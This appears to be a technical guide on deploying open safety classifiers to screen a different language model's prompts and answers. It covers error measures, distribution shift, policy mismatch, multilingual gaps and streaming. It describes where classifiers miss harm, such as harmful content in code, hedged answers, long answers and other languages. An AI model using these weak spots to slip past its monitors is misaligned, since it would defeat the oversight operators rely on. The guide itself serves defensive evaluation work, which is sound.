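# Using a safety classifier to guard a model it was not built with

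## What a safety classifier does, and what changes when the guarded model changes

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text going into or coming out of a language model, called the guarded model, as allowed or not allowed. It applies a safety policy, which is a written set of content categories to block or allow. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known examples. Anthropic guards some of its Claude models with constitutional classifiers, which it trains on synthetic text generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content. Many safety classifiers are themselves language models, usually smaller than the one they guard. Developers add them because a model trained to refuse harmful requests will sometimes comply, and a separate check may catch the result.

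Meta, Google and others let anyone download their safety classifiers, so people often use them to guard language models that the developers never tested them on. Transfer is how much of a classifier's accuracy remains when it guards a different model.

### From prompt to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with an example. A user asks a chatbot, "How do you buy a tiger in America?", and the chatbot replies that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The question doesn't violate the policy, but the reply does because it encourages theft, which falls under the category of criminal planning.

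Llama Guard receives this conversation in a longer text that also contains the policy's categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, and the required format of the verdict. It then generates either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the number of the violated category. For the tiger conversation, the correct output is "safe" when Llama Guard is told to assess the user and "unsafe" when it is told to assess the chatbot.

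A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one, and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the classifier's score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the application withholds any answer that scores above it. If the tiger answer scored 0.93, a threshold of 0.5 would block it and a threshold of 0.95 would let it through. Some classifiers use a more elaborate rule. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier that checks answers while the guarded model is still writing them. The classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer when one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70.

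An input classifier reads only the user's prompt, so it would have correctly let the tiger question through. An output classifier scores the answer, with or without the prompt. An exchange classifier is an output classifier that reads the answer together with the whole conversation before it. The extra context matters when an answer is unclear on its own. For example, "Sure, here is the recipe" could refer to soup or to something dangerous. The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first scores the prompt by itself, then scores the growing answer in batches of tokens, taking the conversation into account each time.

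The correct labels for a prompt and its answer can differ in either direction. If someone asks how to commit arson, a refusal and an account of how fire investigators work are both safe answers. Output classifiers do not always separate the two labels. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced the answers in a set of conversations with a single space, which cannot be harmful, and had Llama Guard classify it. Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% when the prompt was safe and 29% when the prompt was unsafe, so it was still partly classifying the prompt.

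### Measures of error

One example is enough to calculate most of the usual measures. Suppose a guarded model produces 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of the harmful answers and 99 of the harmless ones.

- The base rate, the share of all answers that are in fact harmful, is 1%.
- Recall, the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags, is 90%; the other 10 answers are misses.
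- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags, is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.
- Precision, the share of flagged answers that are in fact harmful, is 90 out of 189, or 48%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 62%.
- The threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks, might be 0.5 here; raising it to 0.8 would remove some of the 99 false alarms and probably lose some of the 90 hits.
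- AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, is the chance that a random harmful answer scores higher than a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.98 means the right order in 98 pairs out of 100.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would flag 900 harmful answers and 90 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 91% and F1 to 90% with no improvement in the classifier.

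Real traffic is more like the sparse batch. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports a base rate of 0.88% for harassment in one production system. By contrast, 53% of the answers were harmful in the data that Inan and colleagues labelled to train and test Llama Guard. An F1 score from a test set with so many harmful answers poorly predicts F1 in use, even if the guarded model never changes.

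### The underlying model, the source models and the guarded model

Three models have separate roles in transfer and are easy to confuse. The underlying model is the pretrained model that the developers fine-tuned to make the classifier. The source models are those whose outputs the developers used as training examples. The guarded model is whichever model the operator later puts the classifier in front of.

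*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its underlying models are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, but its source models are a wider group. The team took unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a model without safety training, because safety-trained models rarely produce any. It took answers with reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, from QwQ, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from DeepSeek's. It also added answers written by people. An operator who uses Qwen3Guard to check DeepSeek-R1 is therefore guarding one of its source models but not its underlying model, whereas a Llama model would be neither.

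At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used it to guard Claude Opus 4, a much larger one. Both are Claude models, but we can infer little from that about whether the classifier's training data resembled what Opus 4 writes. A classifier built from the same underlying model as the one it guards shares pretrained knowledge with it, but training on labelled examples of the guarded model's answers is more relevant for an output classifier.

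A safety classifier can perform poorly on a model's answers even when the two share an underlying model. Llama Guard is built on Llama2-7b, and its training answers came from an internal Llama checkpoint at Meta. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten models' answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safety training. Its F1 was lowest on the answers from Llama2, at 44.4%, compared with 74.6% on those from Koala.

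Eight of the nine classifiers in the test, including several with no special connection to Llama, had their lowest F1 on Llama2's answers, so this result doesn't show that family resemblance between a classifier and the model it guards does harm. A likely explanation is that Llama2 refused more of the prompts. That would leave fewer harmful answers in its share of the test, and the lower base rate alone would reduce F1.

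### Why a classifier should transfer

Whether a text is harmful under a policy does not depend on which model wrote it. The advice to steal a tiger encourages theft whether it comes from Llama, from Claude or from a person at a keyboard. The notation of Liu and colleagues makes the same point: an output classifier estimates p(Y | X, R), the probability of a label Y given the prompt X and the answer R, and the model that produced R appears nowhere in the expression. Two guarded models that give the same answer to the same prompt get the same score. A classifier that had learned its policy perfectly could move anywhere without loss. (This argument covers only classifiers that read text. An activation probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activations, has no such independence.)

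In practice, people move classifiers between models on roughly this basis. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), argues that classifiers built for ordinary language models can also guard models that write out long reasoning, because both kinds of model have similar input and output formats. It adds that these classifiers are limited in judging the reasoning itself. A shared format lets the classifier run on the new model's text but doesn't ensure that it classifies the text accurately.

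### Why it can fail to

Every real classifier has learned its policy imperfectly and makes more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. Language models differ in how often they produce each kind.

Chat models write differently enough that a classifier can tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Asking a similar group of four models for plain text without formatting lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, so the models differ in more than formatting. Among four sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Replacing a model with a larger one from the same family therefore probably changes the text less than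 replacing it with another company's model. Either change is a distribution shift, which means that the texts a safety classifier checks in use differ from those in its training data. Some differences, such as common opening phrases, have nothing to do with harm, so the shift causes errors only when it brings more of the answers that the classifier handles badly.

The arithmetic is simple. Sort the guarded model's harmful answers into K kinds. Let pₖ be the share of kind k among them, and mₖ the share of that kind which the classifier misses. Then

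overall miss rate = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p_K m_K

and recall is one minus this sum. The same formula gives the false-positive rate if the kinds are kinds of harmless answer and mₖ is the share of each that the classifier wrongly flags. The m's describe the classifier and the p's describe the guarded model. A new guarded model brings new p's.

A hypothetical classifier misses 5% of plain harmful answers, 20% of those hedged with caveats, and 60% of those embedded in code or long reasoning.

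| Kind of harmful answer | Missed by the classifier | Share of the old model's harmful answers | Share of the new model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 80% | 40% |
| Hedged | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| In code or long reasoning | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **10%** | **26%** |
| **Recall** | | **90%** | **74%** |

The three kinds of harmful answer contribute 4, 3 and 3 percentage points to the miss rate on the old model, and 2, 6 and 18 on the new one. The unchanged classifier therefore misses 260 of every 1,000 harmful answers, up from 100. Tests on the old model would have given little warning of this, because only one in twenty of its harmful answers was of the kind that now accounts for most of the misses.

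*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) is about prediction from tables of data, but it proves a general result that limits how much recall can change here. The change in average error equals the size of the shift in the mix, times the gap between the highest and lowest error on any kind, times a factor between −1 and 1. The size of the shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, which in the example is half of 40 + 15 + 25, or 40%. The gap is 60 minus 5, or 55 points. Recall could therefore have changed by at most 22 points, and it fell by 16. The last factor depends on the direction of the shift, so recall would have risen if the new model had produced more plain answers and fewer embedded ones. A classifier that missed 10% of every kind would keep its 90% recall under any mix.

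Real classifiers are seldom so even, partly because their training data are not. Lenin and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0 contained any safe text before the harm began. The resulting classifier had largely learned to judge the prompt. When tested on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A guarded model that tends to start with a harmless explanation and become harmful later would have exposed this weakness.

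Medical researchers have met the same problem in diagnostic tests, where recall is called sensitivity. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests make most of their errors on borderline cases, so sensitivity varies with how many borderline patients a population contains. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) reports an example. The same pathologists examined stomach tissue from two groups of patients under a microscope and detected 96.2% of *Helicobacter pylori* infections in the Portuguese group and 66.3% in the Mozambican group. Among the detected infections, 5.0% of the Portuguese cases and 20.6% of the Mozambican cases were mild. The paper suggests only that lighter infections may explain the gap, and the groups differed in other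 ways too, but the formula predicts this pattern.

The formula assumes that the miss rate within each kind of answer stays fixed, but it may not. A new model could write code in a style that raises the miss rate on code from 60% to 70%, or it could produce a kind of answer that was not in the old mix. The changed mix would then explain only part of the loss.

### Input classifiers

Most of this does not apply to an input classifier, because it never receives the guarded model's output. If the same users send the same prompts, replacing the guarded model does not change the classifier's scores, recall or false-positive rate. Its policy can usually stay the same too. The Qwen Team, for example, counts a prompt as harmful if it raises a harmful topic or tries to elicit an unsafe answer, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

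The consequences of a miss depend on the guarded model, since a harmful prompt does damage only if the model answers it. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 gave substantially more unsafe answers than OpenAI's o3-mini to identical harmful requests. As another invented example, suppose an input classifier misses 100 harmful prompts a day. A guarded model that complies with 5% of them produces 5 harmful answers, and one that complies with 40% produces 40. The classifier's recall is the same in both cases, but an operator who judged it adequate for the first model would be wrong to assume the same for the second.

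The guarded model also determines which innocent prompts lead to harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues describe an ordinary question about a pesticide's toxicity, where the answer drifts after several paragraphs into how to make the pesticide. This may happen with one model but not another. An input classifier cannot tell the two models apart, and blocking the question would be a false positive.

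## Checking what the classifier was trained on, which policy it enforces and what it can read

Before testing a safety classifier, an operator can check the developers' papers and the model card (the description that accompanies a downloadable model) for its source models, safety policy, input format, context length, languages, streaming support and licence. Some of these can rule a classifier out at once. For example, a classifier that cannot process Arabic will not suit an operator with Arabic-speaking users, however accurate it is in English. The source models and policy seldom settle the choice alone, but they help the operator decide which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

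Anyone can download Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and several other classifiers. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's classifier, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM's. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of the group, from the French company Mistral AI. In the table, B stands for a billion parameters, the learned numbers inside a model.

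| Classifier | Underlying model | Where its training answers came from | Policy | What its makers say about use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama2-7b | An internal Llama checkpoint | Six categories, written in the prompt | Users can swap in their own categories |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Mostly synthetic text, with Gemini as the default generator | Six harm types | Users should adjust the threshold to their use |
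| WildGuard | A 7B model | Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, plus GPT-4 | 13 subcategories under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses | It can moderate conversations between people and language models |
| Granite Guardian | Granite 3.0 (2B, 8B) | Two Granite models, Mixtral, other models and synthetic text | General harm, specific harms, jailbreaks and errors in answers based on retrieved documents | It works with "any large language model" |
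| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | Qwen models, DeepSeek-R1 and its derivatives, and people | Eight categories for answers, nine for prompts | It is an off-the-shelf tool but not a complete solution |
| Shieldstral | Ministral-3B | Many public datasets and synthetic rewrites | Whatever yes/no question the operator writes | It is a "flexible drop-in guardrail" |

The claims in the last column are mostly about compatibility, and "any large language model" promises no particular recall on a particular model.

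The version of a classifier matters as much as its name, because its policy and the inputs it can read may change between versions. Nvidia's first Aegis policy, in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and Galinkin, 2024), had 13 critical and 9 sparse risk categories. Its successor, *Aegis2.0* (2025), has 12 core and 9 fine-grained categories, and the classifier trained on it is called Llama3.1-AegisGuard. Meta designed the first Llama Guard to accept new categories, but Calvi and colleagues list Llama Guard 4 as a 12B classifier that has a fixed policy and reads images as well as text. They list OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a 20B classifier that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, as accepting a policy at run time.

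### Source models

The operator should compare the guarded model with the source models in size, age and how they answer. WildGuard's eight source models were OLMo-7B-Instruct, GPT-3.5, Vicuna-7b, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and three models from the Dolphin series. Most are small, and all date from 2024 or before. An operator guarding a 2026 model that reasons at length before answering should assume that WildGuard was trained on little text like that model's output.

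How the developers obtained the answers also matters. Rao and colleagues gave each source model a prompt with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. They then found that many of an early classifier's mistakes involved compliant answers with caveats and warnings, so they had GPT-4 write more answers like these. WildGuard was therefore trained on hedged answers, one of the kinds that the hypothetical classifier in the previous section handled badly. Padhi and colleagues did something similar for Granite Guardian. After a first round of 7,000 labelled exchanges, they ran an early version on new exchanges and sent the 1,000 it was least certain about to people for labelling.

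A classifier's training data can include only a few thousand answers. Google generated more than 100,000 synthetic examples for ShieldGemma but kept only 10,500 for training, about half of them with answers and the rest prompts alone. Shieldstral, by contrast, was trained on 54.1 million samples, of which 45.2 million are text from public datasets. An operator can hardly list the source models for a collection that large, so the names of the datasets are a better guide to what the classifier was trained on.

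A developer's own test set usually resembles the classifier's training data, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well the classifier will guard a new model. Zeng and colleagues report that ShieldGemma beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on Google's test data, but they acknowledge that ShieldGemma, unlike GPT-4, had been trained on similar data.

### Safety policy

Two classifiers can disagree about an answer and both be correct under their own policies. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts, and the guarded model replies sympathetically and urges them to talk to a friend, but gives no helpline. This reply violates Llama Guard's policy, which counts any answer to someone expressing an intent to self-harm as inappropriate if it lacks links to health resources, "even if entirely supportive" (Inan et al.). Qwen3Guard's category covers content that advocates self-harm, encourages it or details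 methods, so the same reply is safe under that policy.

Policies also differ in what they cover. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian have a category for profanity, but the first Llama Guard does not. Qwen3Guard has categories for copyright violation and for false information about governments, historical events and public figures. Llama Guard's drugs category includes illegal use of tobacco and alcohol.

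Such a policy mismatch can easily be mistaken for poor transfer. Suppose an operator agrees with Qwen3Guard about supportive replies but uses Llama Guard. The old guarded model always added a helpline, and the new one does so in 60% of its replies to distressed users. Even if Llama Guard applied its policy perfectly, it would flag none of the old model's supportive replies and 400 of every 1,000 from the new one, because they lack a helpline. The operator would see the false-positive rate on these replies jump from 0% to 40%. The cause is a rule that the operator does not want, but the operator might conclude that Llama Guard cannot read the new model's text. Training it on thousands more of the new model's answers would not lower the rate if they were labelled under Llama Guard's current policy.

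To distinguish policy mismatches from classifier errors, the operator can collect the answers on which the classifier disagrees with the operator's own labels and have someone relabel them under the classifier's written policy. If the new label matches the classifier's, the disagreement is a policy mismatch. Otherwise it is an error, and only errors count against transfer.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* most clearly measures how much a policy difference can matter. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that reasonable policies treat differently. To find such content, the team split its training data in two. It trained a stricter and a looser classifier on one half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then ran both on the other half and labelled the items they disagreed on "controversial". An operator can treat this label as unsafe (strict mode) or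 safe (loose mode).

Switching the 8B version from strict to loose mode raised its F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 68.8% to 81.3%, but lowered it on the Aegis prompts from 91.4% to 76.0%. The classifier and the texts were the same in both modes, so these differences of 12 to 15 points came entirely from how each mode classified borderline cases. An operator who saw a drop that large after changing the guarded model would probably blame the new model.

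The switch had a much smaller effect on answers, changing F1 by less than two points on six of seven English test sets and by 6.3 points on the other. The Qwen Team suggests that the people who built these datasets disagree mainly about borderline prompts, which some would block and others would let through and then check the answer. If so, policy mismatch is a bigger worry for input classifiers than for output classifiers. The opposite is true of changes in the guarded model.

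A classifier makes more errors when its policy lacks a category than when the category is borderline. The Qwen Team also tested classifiers on its own Chinese texts about politically sensitive topics. When classifying the answers, Qwen3Guard-8B reached an F1 of 90.4% in strict mode, compared with 28.0% for Llama Guard 3, 22.9% for Llama Guard 4 and 17.7% for WildGuard. Language explains only part of this gap, since WildGuard scored 75.4% on a Chinese translation of BeaverTails, a general safety dataset. The test set follows Qwen3Guard's policy, so the result mostly shows that the other classifiers were built to enforce different policies.

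The written policy also only approximates what a classifier has learned, because the classifier learns from labels. GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's training data, and when Rao and colleagues compared 500 of these labels with human ones, the two agreed on 95% of refusals but only 82% of judgments about harmful answers. An operator should therefore read some labelled examples as well as the definitions, if the developers have published any examples.

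### Policies supplied at run time

Llama Guard's categories are in its prompt, so an operator can rewrite them without retraining the model. Meta had to train the classifier to use the list. For some training examples, Meta removed a random selection of the categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. For others, it removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". It also shuffled the category numbers so that Llama Guard could not memorise which number meant which harm. If this training worked perfectly, deleting "criminal planning" from the list would change the verdict on the advice to steal a tiger from "unsafe" to "safe".

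Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, using first Meta's categories and then OpenAI's. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus their descriptions and two to four examples of each. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856. Most of Llama Guard's improvement came from adding the descriptions and examples, so an operator who replaces the policy should probably write examples too, including harmless texts that look harmful, as Inan and colleagues did.

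Shieldstral takes the idea further with a prompt that contains a general instruction setting the context and strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to judge. Mistral AI argues for this design in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), saying that no single set of categories is correct because the same content may be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform.

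Most of the training taught the classifier to answer the specific question asked. The same text appeared with several questions, so the correct answer for an arson threat was "yes" for violence and "no" for a neighbouring category. For the hardest pairs, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that they violated one category but not the most similar one. Calvi and colleagues then tested the classifier on 52 narrow categories, which they had drawn up separately from the training categories, with different names and boundaries. Both texts in a test pair could be harmful, and the classifier had to flag only the one that the question described.

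On this test gpt-oss-safeguard scored an F1 of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Earlier stages of Shieldstral's training did far worse on a similar validation set. Before safety training, the underlying model flagged nothing. After training on public datasets alone, F1 was 61.1% and recall 46.0%, so the classifier missed more than half of the violations of policies it had not seen. Adding the rewritten pairs raised F1 to 84.4%. A classifier may therefore not follow the operator's policy even if its prompt has a space for one. *Aegis2.0* also found that training data affected how well a classifier handled new policies. Adding examples of conversations that had to stay on a given topic improved its classifier on categories defined at run time.

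These scores make run-time policies a reasonable first remedy for mismatch. But they come from synthetic texts and short questions about one kind of harm, and a company's real policy is likely to contain exceptions, cross-references and vague words. A run-time policy also does not directly address distribution shift. If a classifier misses harm in computer code, a better definition of harm may not help.

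### Rules for particular domains

General safety categories were not written for banks or law firms. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. They extracted over 1,000 rules, had language models with weak safety training write texts that broke each rule, and then produced harmless texts on the same subjects. They ran 19 classifiers on these texts.

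| Classifier | Messaging platforms | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 37.0 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.7 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 51.3 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 85.0 |

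The figures are F1 scores in per cent. ShieldGemma's recall was about 1% in finance and law, most likely because insider trading and forged court filings fit none of the six harm types in its policy. Granite Guardian has a category for actions that violate "moral or legal standards", which may be why it did so much better. Policy cannot be the only reason for ShieldGemma's results, because it was also weak on messaging platforms, where its hate speech and harassment categories should apply.

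Upgrading a classifier can make it worse at enforcing some policies. In the Llama Guard rows, F1 rose by 12 points on messaging platforms from version 2 to version 4 but fell by 42 points on the EU AI Act. An operator in a regulated business who installed the newer version without checking could lose most of the coverage they need.

F1 scores also have to be compared with chance. Each harmful text in the benchmark has a harmless counterpart, so random guessing would score about 50%. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 scored between 46% and 52% in every domain, with recall between 44% and 53%, so its 48.1% in law is no evidence that it recognises legal misconduct.

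### Input format and context length

The classifier must receive the same parts of the conversation in use that it received in training. Granite Guardian can check whether a retrieved document supports an answer, but only if the application gives it the document. Its jailbreak category applies to prompts, not answers. Kang and colleagues found that classifiers were more reliable on conversations than on isolated requests, so an application that removes earlier turns may discard useful evidence.

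The layout of prompts and answers can also affect how well a classifier works. Shieldstral's developers trained it on seven families of formatting, from bracketed labels to Markdown, so that it would not depend on one. If a classifier's developer reports no such variation, the operator has good reason to copy the original template exactly.

Some classifiers judge one category at a time. ShieldGemma's prompt contains one harm type, and Zeng and colleagues take the highest score as the overall verdict. Checking all six harm types takes six calls for each answer and increases the rate of false positives. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and these errors were independent, the combined check would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card recommends one question per policy, but allows a single broad question such as "Is this response unsafe?"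 when the operator needs only an overall verdict.

The policy, the conversation and the answer must all fit within the classifier's context length, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Meta trained Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, Google trained ShieldGemma on up to about 8,000, and Mistral AI trained Shieldstral on up to 32,000. If the policy and instructions take 700 tokens and the conversation 1,400, Llama Guard has about 2,000 left for the answer. The operator would have to cut a 6,000-token answer, which hides the end from the classifier, or split it, which separates a harmful passage from its context. Switching to a guarded model that writes longer answers can create this problem.

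A classifier's advertised maximum input length may be longer than the inputs it was trained on. Shieldstral can in theory accept 256,000 tokens, but Mistral AI recommends staying within 32,000 and warns that the classifier can be less reliable on very long documents.

### Languages

A classifier trained mostly on English may fail badly in other languages without any sign of it, since it still returns a verdict. The Qwen Team tested several classifiers on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of harmful and harmless prompts. WildGuard's F1 was 93.9% in English and 17.3% in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode scored 92.1% in English and 88.4% in Arabic. On a different set, of answers, WildGuard's F1 fell less, from 74.5% in English to 44.4% in Arabic.

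Meta fine-tuned the first Llama Guard only on English and gives no assurance about other languages, and Google generated ShieldGemma's synthetic data in English. Shieldstral's model card lists 12 languages. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects according to its developers, but Chinese and English make up 49% of its training data. The team translated material into 15 other languages, and for most of the 119, Qwen3Guard relies on the underlying Qwen3 model's existing language ability. This seems to work fairly well in strict mode, which averaged 83.9% across 30 less common languages in RTP-LX. Loose mode averaged only 43.9%, so an operator who chose it for its results on English prompts could lose much of the protection in other languages.

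The languages to check are those the guarded model will write in, and these can change when the model changes. If the old model answered Arabic questions in English and the new one answers in Arabic, the output classifier has to read a new language even though the users are the same.

### Streaming and tokenizers

Chat applications usually show an answer as the model writes it. If the classifier needs the complete answer, the operator must either delay the answer or risk showing the user harmful text before it is checked. An operator can run an ordinary classifier repeatedly on a growing answer, but this wastes computation because the classifier rereads the earlier text each time. Running it after every 32 tokens of a 320-token answer means processing 1,760 tokens of answer text. A second version of Qwen3Guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, processes each token once and labels it immediately. It flags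 an answer when it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial. Its F1 score is on average about two points lower than that of the version that reads whole answers.

The streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, does depend on Qwen3's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The classifier takes these numbers as input. In Qwen3's vocabulary, for example, 872 stands for "user", but in another developer's vocabulary it would normally stand for something else. Qwen's model card therefore describes the classifier as best suited to models that share Qwen3's tokenizer. For any other model, the operator has to turn the output back into text, split it again with Qwen3's tokenizer, and feed the new tokens to the classifier step by step.

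This is possible but awkward, mainly because the two tokenizers split words in different places. If the guarded model has produced "harm", the next piece might be "ful" or "less", and Qwen3's tokenizer may have a single token for the whole word. The conversion program has to wait for the word to finish or risk sending the classifier a sequence it would seldom have seen in training. Waiting should add only a slight delay.

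The conversion need not reduce accuracy much. WildGuard's test set contains answers from the Llama, Mistral and GPT families, which the Qwen Team must have converted into Qwen3 tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B scored an F1 of 77.0% on these answers in strict mode, against 78.9% for the version that reads whole answers. But the test used finished texts, so it would not reveal mistakes in converting a live stream. An operator can check for these by running the same answers through the classifier as live streams and as finished texts, then comparing the verdicts.

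### Licence

Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Other licences may impose conditions, so an operator should read the licence for the exact version of the classifier they plan to use.

Permission to use a classifier doesn't always come with access to its training data, which can help an operator repair it. Rao and colleagues released WildGuard's training data along with the classifier, while Meta released Llama Guard's weights but not its data. An operator can fine-tune either classifier, but can inspect the original examples or mix them with new ones only for WildGuard. A company's lawyers may also care where the labels came from. *Aegis2.0* advertises that its developers used only open models licensed for commercial use to help label the data, and contrasts this with WildGuard's reliance on GPT-4.

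### Filters from cloud platforms

Microsoft and Amazon offer safety classifiers as online services. An application sends text and receives a verdict, so one classifier can serve models from many developers. The operator cannot fine-tune the classifier or examine its weights, so the published policy is especially important. When Inan and colleagues tested Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety in 2023, it covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and scored the severity of each from 0 to 6.

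On Kang and colleagues' benchmark, the Azure filter had an F1 of 20.7% on rules for streaming platforms and 0% on finance. The F1 of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail ranged from 28.3% on the EU AI Act to 80.2% on cybersecurity. As with ShieldGemma, low scores in specialised domains may reflect a narrow policy more than an inability to read the text. A bank that relied on either filter to catch financial misconduct would be poorly protected, whichever model the filter guarded.

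Anyone who rents a model through a cloud platform should also check the platform's current documentation to see whether the filter covers that model and whether it runs by default. Kang and colleagues add that many of these services return a verdict without a probability. The operator then has no score to set a threshold on, and can adjust the filter only through the settings the platform provides.

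## Measuring the classifier on the new model's own outputs

An operator can rule out a classifier using the developers' documents, but has to measure how many of a particular model's harmful answers it will catch. To do this, the operator collects prompts, has the guarded model answer them, and labels the answers independently of the classifier. The operator then runs the classifier on the answers and computes its recall and false-positive rate for this model alone. Repeating the test with the old model's answers to the same prompts shows how much accuracy the classifier lost in the move.

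### Collecting prompts and labelling answers

The best prompts are a random sample of those the operator's own users send. They give a realistic false-positive rate and an estimate of the base rate, but usually produce few harmful answers. Most operators will therefore need a second set of prompts that try to elicit harm, such as a public collection of jailbreaks. Results for the two sets should be kept separate, because recall measured on answers to jailbreaks is an estimate only for jailbreaks. The guarded model should answer with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), sampling settings and length limit it will use in deployment, since any of these can change its answers.

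Labellers need the operator's policy and should not see the classifier's verdicts, which could sway them. They also need a rule for mixed answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an operator could copy. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry the behaviour out. For most kinds of harm, an answer violates the policy if either score is 2. An answer that condemns burglary and then explains step by step how to defeat a particular lock would score 0 and 2, so it would count as harmful.

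People seem to agree fairly well on the final verdict. Nine MLCommons reviewers independently labelled 40 answers, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.88 on the verdict (1 is perfect agreement) but only 0.54 and 0.63 on its two component scores. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 answers. MLCommons's earlier safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), took the majority vote of three raters for each answer, which takes more labelling but corrects many individual mistakes.

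Language models are cheaper labellers, but their labels depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 prompts for a single judge, Anthropic's Sonnet. The judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Across six models, rewording alone moved the harmful rate by 10.8 percentage points on average. An operator who labels with a language model should settle the wording first and check a few hundred of the model's labels against human ones.

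Small labelling errors distort measured recall a lot when harm is rare. Suppose a model gives 7,000 answers, 140 of them harmful, and the classifier flags 126 of those, for a recall of 90%. If the labellers wrongly mark 1% of the 6,860 harmless answers as harmful, they add about 69 answers to the harmful set, and the classifier rightly flags almost none of these. Measured recall falls to 61%. To correct this, a second person only has to recheck the 209 or so answers labelled harmful. They need to recheck all of them, including the ones the classifier flagged. Otherwise, harmless answers that were both mislabelled and flagged would still count as correct detections, and measured recall would be too high.

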